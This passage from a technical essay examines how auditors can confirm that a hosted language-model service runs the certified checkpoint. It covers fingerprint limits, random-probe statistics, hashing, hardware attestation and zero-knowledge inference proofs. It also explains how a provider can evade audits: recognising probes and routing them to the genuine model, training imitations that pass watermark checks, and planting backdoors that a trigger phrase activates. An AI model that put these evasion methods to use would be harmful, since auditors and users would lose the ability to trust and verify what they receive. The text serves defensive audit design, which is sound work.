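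A check isn't unsafe just because many models share each signature. Many files share each hash too, and a hash is usually shorter than LLMmap's signature. But with a good hash, nobody knows how to find two such files, because its designers made sure that any change to a file scrambles the result. The designers of an embedding want small changes to move it only slightly, so that legitimate variation stays below the threshold. A small dishonest change to the model can therefore stay below it as well.

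Suppose a model has three weights, a, b and c, and its fingerprint is the single number a + b. Raising a by 1 and lowering b by 1 leaves the fingerprint unchanged, and so does any change to c. In general, if a smooth formula turns n weights into k numbers, there are at least n − k independent directions in which a tiny change to the weights has almost no effect on the result. When n is 7 billion and k is 384, n − k is nearly as large as n. Most of these changes probably do nothing interesting, but an auditor can't tell from the fingerprint which ones do.

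*Under manipulations, are some AI models harder to audit?* (Godinot, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2024) studies the same problem for checks based on a model's answers. In its setting, a company shows the auditor one model and then switches to another, which must give the same answers to all the auditor's questions. The paper calls the set of models that meet this condition the version space.

The paper's main example is fairness. Suppose a bank's model judges 1,000 loan applicants in each of two groups. The auditor looks at 100 decisions from each group and finds that the model approves half of both. The bank could keep those 200 decisions, then approve everyone else in one group and reject everyone else in the other. The model would then approve 950 applicants from one group and 50 from the other, but an auditor who repeated the original questions would not detect the change.

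Godinot and colleagues prove that if the company's models can fit any data, no way of choosing the questions gives a better guarantee than random sampling. This holds even if the auditor chooses each question based on earlier answers, because such a model's answer to one question gives no information about its answers to the others. In their experiments on tabular data, more flexible models left more room for manipulation.

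Careless changes to language models are easier to detect than the theorem suggests. Fine-tuning tends to affect unrelated answers too, which is why model equality testing could use prompts from Wikipedia to detect that a model had been fine-tuned on code. A provider who deliberately confines a change to certain requests is harder to catch.

### How often random probes miss a change

If the changed behaviour appears on a share r of queries, N probes chosen at random all miss it with probability

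(1 − r)^N

| Share of queries affected | Chance that 8 probes all miss | 200 probes | 10,000 probes | Probes needed for a 95% chance of a hit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 43% | Almost 0 | Almost 0 | 29 |
| 1% | 92% | 13% | Almost 0 | 299 |
| 0.1% | 99% | 82% | 0.005% | 2,995 |
| 1 in a million | Over 99.99% | 99.98% | 99% | About 3 million |

The last column is the rule of three in reverse, since N is roughly 3/r.

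These figures are too favorable to the auditor, because they assume one changed answer is enough to expose the service. A real test has to tolerate some odd answers. API-TAIL, for instance, allows 5 to 8 very surprising answers out of 200. If a change affects 1% of queries, 200 probes contain more than five changed answers less than 2% of the time.

Also, r is a share of the auditor's probes, which may differ from what customers ask. If 5% of customers' requests are medical and the auditor sends none, a change that affects only medical answers has an r of zero in the audit.

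Random probing works best against resellers who substitute a cheaper model to save money. Substituting it on 1% of requests saves less than 1% of the cost, so a worthwhile fraud has to affect enough requests for probes to find it. But a change can be dangerous even if it affects very few prompts. For example, a model might refuse every harmful request unless the prompt contains one particular phrase, which random probes would almost never include. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022) proves, under standard cryptographic assumptions, that some hidden modifications cannot be found with any practical number of queries.

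### When the provider recognises the audit

Cai and colleagues consider a provider that answers known test questions with the genuine model and all other questions with a cheaper one. The auditor then receives only answers from the genuine model, so no statistical test of those answers can reveal the substitution.

Recognising only some of the auditor's probes is less damaging than recognising all of them. Suppose a provider uses a substitute on 10% of ordinary requests, but recognises a share s of the probes and always sends those to the audited checkpoint. The probability that N probes all miss the substitute is (1 − 0.1·(1 − s))^N. With 200 probes, this probability is almost zero if the provider recognises none of them and about 13% if it recognises nine in ten. More probes would still help in the second case, but if the provider recognises every probe, the audit fails however many the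 auditor sends.

The most sensitive tests often use the queries that are easiest to recognize, since few customers ask for a random sequence of 500 words or send only the letter "x". Richardeau and colleagues assume that the service is honest, and they call recognition an open problem for every method that relies on specific queries. They argue that a provider that passed FLIPS's requests to a proper random number generator could be caught because the output would be suspiciously random, but this wouldn't catch a provider that passed them to the audited checkpoint.

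Keeping the audit questions secret offers some protection. *Ventor-QTest* points out that a provider can look up any question on a public list, and that a hidden list only delays the problem, since its questions may leak or become familiar through repeated use. Writing new questions for each audit stops the provider from preparing answers in advance, but the provider still sees each question when it arrives and may guess its purpose.

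The next step is to make the questions look ordinary, as the rank-based uniformity test does by taking its prompts from real conversations with ChatGPT. But *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* doesn't test the method against a provider that knows how it works.

*KBF* tries to combine ordinary questions with high sensitivity by asking about facts at the edge of a model's knowledge. Most models answer questions about famous facts correctly, and a model's answers about very obscure facts vary from one attempt to the next. For some facts in between, a model keeps giving the same answer, right or wrong, while other models often give different ones. The auditor uses the official API to generate candidate facts with numerical answers, asks about each several times under different settings, and keeps those with stable answers. In a test with four models, each model repeated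 its recorded answers 84% to 93% of the time, while the other models gave those same answers 44% to 79% of the time.

The auditor then tests whether a service's answers differ from the recorded ones more often than the official model's answers differ when it is asked the same questions again. Among 16 commercial models, this test detected all 155 swaps to a model in the same price tier or a cheaper one, and it raised no false alarms in 16 trials without a swap. Generating 3,696 new questions for six leading models cost $7.07.

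The check tolerates considerable differences. The official Claude Sonnet 4.6 disagreed with its own recorded answers 1.3% of the time, while one reseller's version disagreed with them 5.4% of the time and still passed. The paper also says that the method isn't secure against a provider that recognises the probes perfectly.

*Robust ML Auditing using Prior Knowledge* (2025) observes that a company can manipulate an audit more easily if it sees all the questions before answering any. Auditors can remove that advantage by spreading the questions over time and across ordinary accounts. The paper also recommends that auditors use private knowledge of which answers are plausible, so they can spot manipulated ones.

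*Manipulation-Proof Oblivious Audits against Deceptive Model Providers* (2026) goes further by cryptographically hiding the auditor's queries from the provider. This prevents the provider from recognizing an audit by the content of its queries, but the provider has to take part in the protocol. If only auditors used the protocol, its use would reveal an audit. Either the provider would then have to commit to one model for everybody, or customers' requests would need the same protection.

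### When the model imitates the reference

A provider who knows how a check measures distance can train a modified model to make that distance small. The provider then does not need to recognise the auditor, because the modified model gives the expected answers to anyone who asks the check's questions.

*Auditor-Assisted Summary-Channel Verification for Hosted LLM Identity Substitution* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) measured how well its own check, SUMMARK, resists imitation. SUMMARK adds a watermark, a deliberately planted signal, to the short summaries of reasoning that some services display alongside their answers. This requires the provider's cooperation, which a fingerprint does not. For each enrolled model, the auditor secretly selects about 30% of the vocabulary and trains a small add-on that makes the model favour those tokens in its summaries.

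The auditor scores a summary by counting its selected tokens, subtracting the average for genuine summaries of that length, and dividing by the standard deviation. If genuine summaries of 100 tokens contain 45 selected tokens on average, with a standard deviation of 5, a 100-token summary with 30 selected tokens gets a score of −3. The auditor rejects summaries that score too low.

On mathematics problems, with the threshold set for 1% false alarms, SUMMARK accepted at most 0.4% of ordinary substitutes' summaries for any of the seven pairs of models tested. But it accepted up to 62.9% of imitations from substitutes trained on the claimed model's summaries, even without access to the secret selection. Another kind of imitation, based on how often each token appeared, succeeded 4% of the time on average and 22% at worst. An auditor who saw only the result for ordinary substitutes would greatly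 overestimate the protection.

Even a genuine summary is weak evidence about the answer returned with it. Zhang, Sun and colleagues note that a provider may produce the two separately, in which case passing the check verifies only the summary.

Someone modifying a language model has more freedom than an impostor trying to fool face recognition. ISO/IEC's *Information technology — Biometric presentation attack detection* (2023), an international standard, deals with attacks at the device that captures the sample, such as a camera. An impostor might wear a mask or hold up a photograph, but has to start with a human body and get past the camera, and perhaps a guard. Someone modifying a language model can adjust billions of numbers and, if the check is public, test the result in private as often as they like. They may also have the audited checkpoint, which they could run whenever the model is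 being checked.

The provider has to disguise the modified model without losing whatever made the change worthwhile, such as lower running costs. This is a real constraint for a much smaller model, which probably can't imitate a large one on every difficult task. A lightly fine-tuned copy starts close to the original and needs less disguising, so the changes that are hardest to detect when the provider isn't hiding them may also be the easiest to hide.

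Some signatures are hard to imitate. Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta (2025) describe one in *Every Language Model Has a Forgery-Resistant Signature*. Most language models scale their final activations to a fixed length before turning them into logits. Vectors of one length lie on a sphere, and the last layer stretches and rotates that sphere into an ellipse, generally in thousands of dimensions, which serves as the model's signature. For a two-dimensional example, suppose the activations have length 1 and the last layer triples the first number and leaves the second unchanged. Every output (u, v) then satisfies (u/3)² + v² = 1. The output (1.8, 0.8) fits, since 0.36 + 0.64 = 1, but (1.8, 1) does not, so it must come from another model.

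The signature even distinguished two successive training checkpoints of the model Olmo 2. An outsider could work out the ellipse from a model's outputs, but the number of queries grows roughly as d³ and the computing time as d⁶, where d is the number of dimensions, which is impractical for large models. This difficulty could stop a reseller from forging the signature, but not the model's own developer, who has the weights. The signature also depends only on the end of the network, so a fine-tuned model with the same final layer has the same ellipse. And the auditor needs log-probabilities for the whole vocabulary, far more than most APIs return.

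### Why robustness figures can mislead

Many fingerprinting papers describe a method as "robust", usually meaning that it still recognises a model after somebody has changed it. *Queries, Representation & Detection* (2024), which covers image classifiers, describes the usual test, which uses "positive" pairs of a model and a stolen copy, and "negative" pairs of two unrelated models. *Reading Between the Lines* (2025) likewise scores language-model fingerprints by how well they separate a model and its derivatives from unrelated models. *SetPrint* (2026) does so with 13 original models and 149 others, including fine-tuned and quantized versions.

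For a certifier, such a "true positive" is often a false acceptance. Someone who used Stemma to certify an exact checkpoint, for example, would accept most of its modified descendants. Stemma's low error rate on unrelated models is little reassurance, because those models don't resemble the original. The descendants also passed without anyone trying to make them pass, so deliberate imitation could only increase the number accepted.

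The text of the biometrics standard on nlfnorm.cz, a Czech information site on product standards, distinguishes two kinds of attacker. An impostor tries to match another person's template, while a concealer only tries to avoid being recognized. The standard requires every evaluation to state which kind it tested. A thief who disguises a stolen model is a concealer, whereas a provider who passes off a modified model as the certified one is an impostor. Showing that a check resists concealers doesn't show that it resists impostors.

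Ownership research does study one way to produce a false match, which is the error a certifier worries about. Zhang, Xu and Zheng warn that a dishonest accuser could choose inputs that make an unrelated model look like their own, then claim to own it. Some fingerprints can therefore give falsely high similarities, but a certifier has to worry about someone manipulating the model rather than the inputs. A certifier would want tests like SUMMARK's, in which researchers train modified models to match the original, then report how many pass.

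### Repeating and combining checks

Suppose an audit has a one-in-three chance of detecting a substitution, close to what API-TAIL achieved in one of its harder cases. The probability that 12 independent monthly audits all miss it is (2/3)^12, or less than 1%. Repeated audits also catch changes the provider makes between audits. But they raise more false alarms, as does checking many services. At a 5% false rejection rate per audit, an honest provider has a 46% chance of failing at least once in the year.

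In *KBF*'s simulations of partial substitution, two rounds of questions gave the method 95% power when cheap substitutes wrote 15% to 34% of the answers, depending on the model. Substitutes of the same class as the original had to write 22% to 55% of them.

Repeating an audit only helps if a later audit could find what an earlier one missed. If the auditor never asks medical questions, 12 audits will miss a change in medical answers just as one would. Repetition also doesn't help if the provider recognises the auditor every time.

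Cai and colleagues suggest combining several weak signals. But fingerprints, statistical tests and sets of difficult problems all rely on the service's answers, so a provider that recognises audits could defeat all of them. Cai and colleagues conclude that no software method available to users works reliably against a determined provider on every service.

Answers that customers have already received would provide more independent evidence. The rank-based test needs only one answer per prompt, so an auditor could apply it to conversations that customers donate afterwards. The provider could not have known which conversations the auditor would examine. However, the auditor would need to know the settings used for each conversation and trust that nobody had edited the text.

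### The licence-plate defence

Richardeau and colleagues accept that someone could deceive FLIPS, which they compare to a licence plate. Forging a plate takes more effort and carries more risk than an ordinary driving offence, and plates remain useful because most drivers don't forge them.

The comparison is persuasive for the failures that seem most common. A provider with a faulty server or an undeclared quantized copy isn't trying to evade anyone, and a simple check can catch the problem. For deliberate evasion, someone also has to build the deception, which may leave evidence inside the company and makes an innocent explanation harder to believe.

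But a model's fingerprint is often harder to read than a licence plate. FLIPS misidentified most samples from new instances as coming from known ones, even though nobody had forged anything. A modified model could also do more damage. A few forged plates do little harm to traffic regulation as a whole, but just one modified model could reach millions of people under a safety certificate that doesn't apply to it.

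An auditor who doubts a model's fingerprint needs a check that doesn't depend on the model's answers, such as an exact comparison of the weights or attestation by the hardware that runs them. This is like checking the number stamped on a car's chassis when the license plate is in doubt.

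## What can prove the match where similarity cannot?

The stronger methods test for exact equality instead of measuring a distance. An auditor can compare file hashes, use hardware attestation to check which software and weights are loaded, or ask for a mathematical proof that particular weights produced a particular answer. Hashing takes almost no computing but covers only a file. Producing a proof that covers the answer itself takes dozens of times as much computing as producing the answer.

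### Hashes and signatures

SHA-256, a common hash function, turns a file of any length into 256 bits. Computers store the letters "a" and "c" as bytes that differ in one bit, but the SHA-256 hash of "a" begins with ca978112 and that of "c" with 2e7d2c03. Changing one bit of a file flips about half the bits of its hash, so the distance between two hashes does not indicate how much the files differ. A lightly fine-tuned copy of the audited checkpoint therefore fails a hash comparison just as an unrelated model does.

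A large model consists of many files, including weights, configuration and token vocabulary. *Signing ML Artifacts* (2025), from an industry group called the Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), explains how to sign them together. The developer hashes each file, lists the hashes in a manifest and signs the manifest. Before using the model, someone else checks the signature, recomputes the hashes and compares them with the list. CoSAI recommends doing this just before loading the model from disk into memory, so that nobody can alter the files after the check. Hashing is quick, taking a little over three minutes for a 400-gigabyte model at 2 gigabytes per second.

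Ordinary signatures depend on a secret key, which the signer has to protect for years. Sigstore, a set of free signing tools, avoids this by tying each signature to an existing online identity and recording it in a public log. Anyone can read the log, so a developer can't quietly sign one file for the auditor and another for everybody else. Google, which released a model-signing library with NVIDIA and the security company HiddenLayer, recommends Sigstore as the default.

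Auditors can sign statements too. CoSAI's scheme allows claims that a model with a given hash has a certain property, such as a test score, and identifies who vouches for each claim. This would tie an audit to exact weights, which the Illinois law doesn't require. The signature shows only who made the claim, not whether the audit was careful.

Even a perfect match applies only to the file that somebody checked. A provider could show the auditor the right file and load a different one, or accidentally leave an old version running on a few servers. Customers receive only text, and nothing in it shows which file produced it.

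### Attestation by the hardware

Some processors can isolate a program from the rest of the machine, including the operator's own system software, and report what they have loaded. Engineers call this a trusted execution environment. As the machine starts, it hashes each component before running it and adds the result to a register that software can extend but not overwrite:

new value = hash(old value, hash of the next component)

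Suppose a machine loads its firmware, operating system, serving program and model weights in that order. The register's final value depends on all four. If the provider loads a fine-tuned checkpoint, the register ends at a different value, and nobody knows how to extend it back to the expected value.

The processor signs the register's contents with a key that can be traced to its manufacturer. According to *EnclaveX* (2026), an NVIDIA graphics chip creates an attestation key when it starts and signs the public half with an identity key embedded in the device. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) describes how a client checks the graphics chip's report together with one from the main processor. The graphics chip releases the keys for the encrypted session only once the chain of signatures is verified.

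Cohere, an AI company, sells an encrypted deployment of this kind. Its *Verifying Your Deployment* describes how a small program on the customer's side checks every connection. The program verifies that the evidence comes from genuine hardware and that the measured software matches an approved list. On machines with AMD processors, it also sends a fresh random number that the evidence must contain, so an old report can't pass. It then confirms that the encryption key belongs to the attested machine and encrypts the customer's request with that key, so no other machine can read it. If any check fails, the program doesn't send the request.

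The measurements cover the boot process, the operating system, a read-only file system and the rules for which programs may run. Cohere doesn't list a separate hash of the model's weights. The report covers the weights only if they are inside the measured file system, or if the serving program fetches them later and checks their hash itself. An auditor would have to find out whether either is true. Cai and colleagues add that outsiders need open serving software and a way to verify the model's hash, since otherwise they can't tell which measurement to expect.

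The protection only slightly reduces the throughput of a busy service. Cai and colleagues ran Llama-3-8B on one H100 chip with and without the protection. With 64 simultaneous requests, throughput fell from 971 to 943 tokens per second, or 2.88%. With a single request, it fell from 117 to 99, or 15.38%. The first token of an answer took 9% longer to arrive with one request and 16% longer with 64. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), a survey, reports an overhead below 7% for an 8-billion-weight Llama model and near zero for one with 70 billion. Most of the overhead comes from moving encrypted data between the main processor and the graphics chip, so it is proportionally smaller for a larger model, which spends more of its time computing.

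The auditor has to trust the chip and its manufacturer. *πCreds* (2026) reports that researchers with physical access to such machines have extracted attestation keys, which voids the guarantee, because anyone who holds a key can sign a report about software that never ran. Vendors don't promise protection against this. NVIDIA's H100 documentation lists "Sophisticated Physical attacks" as out of scope, according to noze's *Zero-knowledge proofs over inference*. That exclusion may be acceptable to a customer who fears remote hackers, but it matters much more when the suspect is the provider, who may own the building where the machines are kept. An auditor could ask for the machines to be kept in an independent data centre, or could inspect and seal them. Purpose-built verification chips are another option, but *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible* (Peigné-Lefebvre,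 Nguyen and Wang) estimates that they would take six to ten years to develop and deploy.

Few customers of the largest AI companies can use attestation. *Beyond Training*, a September 2026 survey of governance tools, found that Google rents out protected machines but doesn't offer attested answers through its Gemini API, and that Anthropic and OpenAI document no such service. By its estimate, providers could adapt existing technology within two to three years if a regulator required attestation.

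### Proving each answer

A cryptographic proof doesn't depend on the chip maker. The provider first publishes a commitment, a short string that fixes the weights without disclosing them. It then sends with each answer a proof that the committed weights turn this prompt into this output. Checking the proof has to be much easier than running the model, and an example with a small matrix shows how that is possible.

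Most of a language model's work consists of multiplying matrices of weights by vectors. Suppose a provider claims that

W = [2 1; 0 3], x = (4, 5), Wx = (13, 15)

where the semicolon separates the rows of W. The auditor picks random numbers r = (7, 2) and computes rW = (14, 13) in advance. If the claim is true, r·(13, 15) must equal (14, 13)·(4, 5), and both are 121. A false result of (13, 16) would give 123 on the left. For a matrix with 10,000 rows and columns, the provider does 100 million multiplications and the auditor only 20,000 per check. If the arithmetic uses remainders after division by a prime number near 2 billion, a wrong result slips through about once in 2 billion tries, provided that the provider fixes the result before learning r.

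Full proof systems link similar checks through every layer of the model. They derive the random numbers for these checks from a hash of what the provider has already committed to, instead of waiting for an auditor to send them. A zero-knowledge proof is also designed to reveal nothing beyond the truth of the claim, so a company can keep its weights secret.

These proofs used to be very slow. Karvonen and colleagues cite a 2025 system that needed about 2,646 seconds per token for Llama-2-7B, and a 2024 system, zkLLM, that needed 986 seconds for the commitment and 803 seconds to prove one pass through Llama-2-13B. *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (Anthropic, November 2026) introduced FlashProve, which handles Llama 4 Maverick, a model with 400 billion weights that uses about 17 billion of them for each token. The same month, *Sable* (Solberg, 2026) described a system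 for models of about 30 billion weights. The table uses figures from *Sable* and from *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (Pogorelec, 2026), and a timing quoted in *Maverick* (2026), a paper on a rival method that shares its name with the Llama model.

| | FlashProve, Llama 4 Maverick | Sable, Qwen2.5-32B |
|---|---|---|
| Time to prove on one graphics chip | 58.8 seconds for one new token after a 1,024-token prompt | 92.5 seconds for 4,096 tokens |
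| Computing compared with ordinary serving | 72 to 94 times | 41 to 50 times |
| Size of the proof | 19 MB | 141 MB |
| Time to check on one processor core | 21 seconds | 19 seconds |
| Keeps the weights secret | Yes | No |
| What one proof covers | By default, the single most probable next token | The whole reply, including random sampling and where it stops |

The overheads have different baselines, so they don't show that Sable is more efficient. FlashProve is also faster in bulk, processing about 110 tokens per second in batches of 24 requests, or roughly 9 seconds per 1,024-token request. Solberg puts the cost of a 4,096-token proof at 6.4 cents, which is about $16 per million tokens. That is too expensive for every chatbot message but not for a sample chosen by an auditor.

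Someone still has to confirm that the commitment was made from the audited checkpoint. With Sable, anyone who has the open weights can do this by recomputing the commitment. FlashProve's commitment hides the weights, so the auditor would have to run or watch the step that creates it, which takes about 39 minutes and covers roughly 16 million requests. The checking software also has to be correct. Anthropic's team proved the protocol's main properties in Lean, a program that checks mathematical proofs, but Pogorelec notes that this doesn't guarantee that the paper, the Lean version and the running code agree.

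The most awkward problem is that both systems' proofs cover a model slightly different from the original. The proofs need exact whole numbers, while graphics chips use rounded floating-point numbers. Solberg's whole-number version of Qwen2.5-32B picks the same most probable token as the original at 86.3% of positions, and the figure for FlashProve is 91% to 93%. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues consider this gap acceptable for proving answers. Song (2026), in *FlashProve-Next*, objects that a provider who honestly serves the ordinary model may be unable to produce a proof. Which view applies depends on the service. There is no gap if the provider serves the whole-number version and the auditor tests that version. If the auditor tested the original, the proof concerns a model that nobody audited, even though Solberg's versions of two newer Qwen models score within two points of their originals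 on two standard benchmarks.

In Song's own design, the provider records the ordinary floating-point computation, and the proof covers randomly chosen blocks of it. With the default of 105 blocks, the chance of missing errors in half of the work is 0.5¹⁰⁵, small enough to withstand a provider who retries an enormous number of times. But the default guarantee covers only answers in which at least half of the work, or half of the generated tokens, breaks the rules. That is enough to search for cheap substitutes, but an edit to one or two layers that weakens a model's refusals could stay below the limit. Lowering the limit to 10% takes 691 samples from each of three pools instead of 105, and about 6.6 times as much proving. The design is also at an early stage, since proving an answer from a model with just 0.6 billion weights took 450 seconds.

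For open models, *Maverick* avoids proofs. The server does the heavy multiplications and the customer's computer checks them as they arrive, so the server does no extra work. For Llama 4, the customer stores 3.3 gigabytes instead of the full 400. This method does not help an auditor of secret weights, and no major laboratory has announced proofs for those either. Сизов (2026), in *Anthropic працює над системою для підтвердження ідентичності моделей штучного інтелекту*, reports that neither Anthropic nor any other laboratory plans to deploy FlashProve.

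### What remains outside the guarantee

Song's design does not cover content from other models, such as external classifiers and the programs that summarise a model's reasoning, unless each has its own commitment. For example, if an auditor certifies a chatbot whose answers pass through a separate safety filter, and the provider later switches off the filter, every proof about the main model still verifies.

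Hidden system prompts cause a similar problem. Sable proves that a model produced an answer from a given prompt, so a checker who can't see the whole prompt can't tell what the provider added. Song's commitment includes the hidden prompts and the sampling rule, and an auditor could record the commitment during the audit. Attestation can also cover prompts and filters if the provider puts them inside the measured software.

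A proof can establish that the model received a certain tool output, such as a search result, but not that the output was true.

Routing is a harder problem because a provider can attach valid proofs to some answers and send other requests to a cheaper model. Customers who require a proof with every answer are safe, but if only auditors require one, the provider can again identify them and reserve the audited model for them. One remedy is for the provider to sign a record of every answer when sending it, before anyone chooses which answers to check.

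### A procedure in layers

An auditor can combine these methods so that the cheap ones run all the time and the expensive ones only when needed. For an open model on attested machines, it could work like this:

1. **At the audit**, the auditor hashes the weights, system prompt, filter and sampling settings, and signs a statement linking the test results to those hashes. The auditor also runs the model many times on the provider's usual equipment, to learn how far an honest service's fingerprint moves.
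2. **At loading**, the measured serving program hashes the weights and adds the result to the register. The auditor's software rejects any machine whose signed report has the wrong value or lacks a fresh random number. This happens again at every restart and on every new server.
3. **In service**, the provider signs a record of each answer, with its prompt, random seed and software version. Every hour, the auditor runs a cheap similarity check on the service.
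4. **When the check fires**, the auditor picks recorded answers at random and replays them with the audited weights and the same seeds.

If the hourly check has a false rejection rate of 1%, it will raise about 88 false alarms a year. Each alarm only triggers a replay, so the auditor can still set a strict threshold. If each one led to an accusation, 88 would be far too many.

The auditor has to allow for some rounding noise, as Token-DiFR does, unless both sides use matching chips and software whose results don't depend on server load. If the tokens match, the recorded answers came from the audited weights or from something that behaves identically on those answers. If they don't match, the auditor suspends the certificate for that service and looks for the cause.

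If the alarms continue after the replay matches, the cause may be a fault in the serving software, like the compiler bug that affected Claude in 2025, which would appear in the replay as well. Repeating the replay on different software can expose such a fault, but the auditor must again tolerate some noise. The records may also be incomplete, so the auditor should ask customers for some of the answers they received and check that the provider's signed log contains them.

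If the weights are secret, the auditor would have to replay the chosen answers on the provider's premises or request zero-knowledge proofs of them. At Solberg's price, proving ten answers for each of the 88 false alarms would cost about $56 a year. Sable itself wouldn't be suitable because its proofs gradually leak the weights, and a proof that hides them may cost more. The provider would also have to serve the whole-number version of the model from the start, because a later proof using that version can't verify an answer the floating-point model gave.
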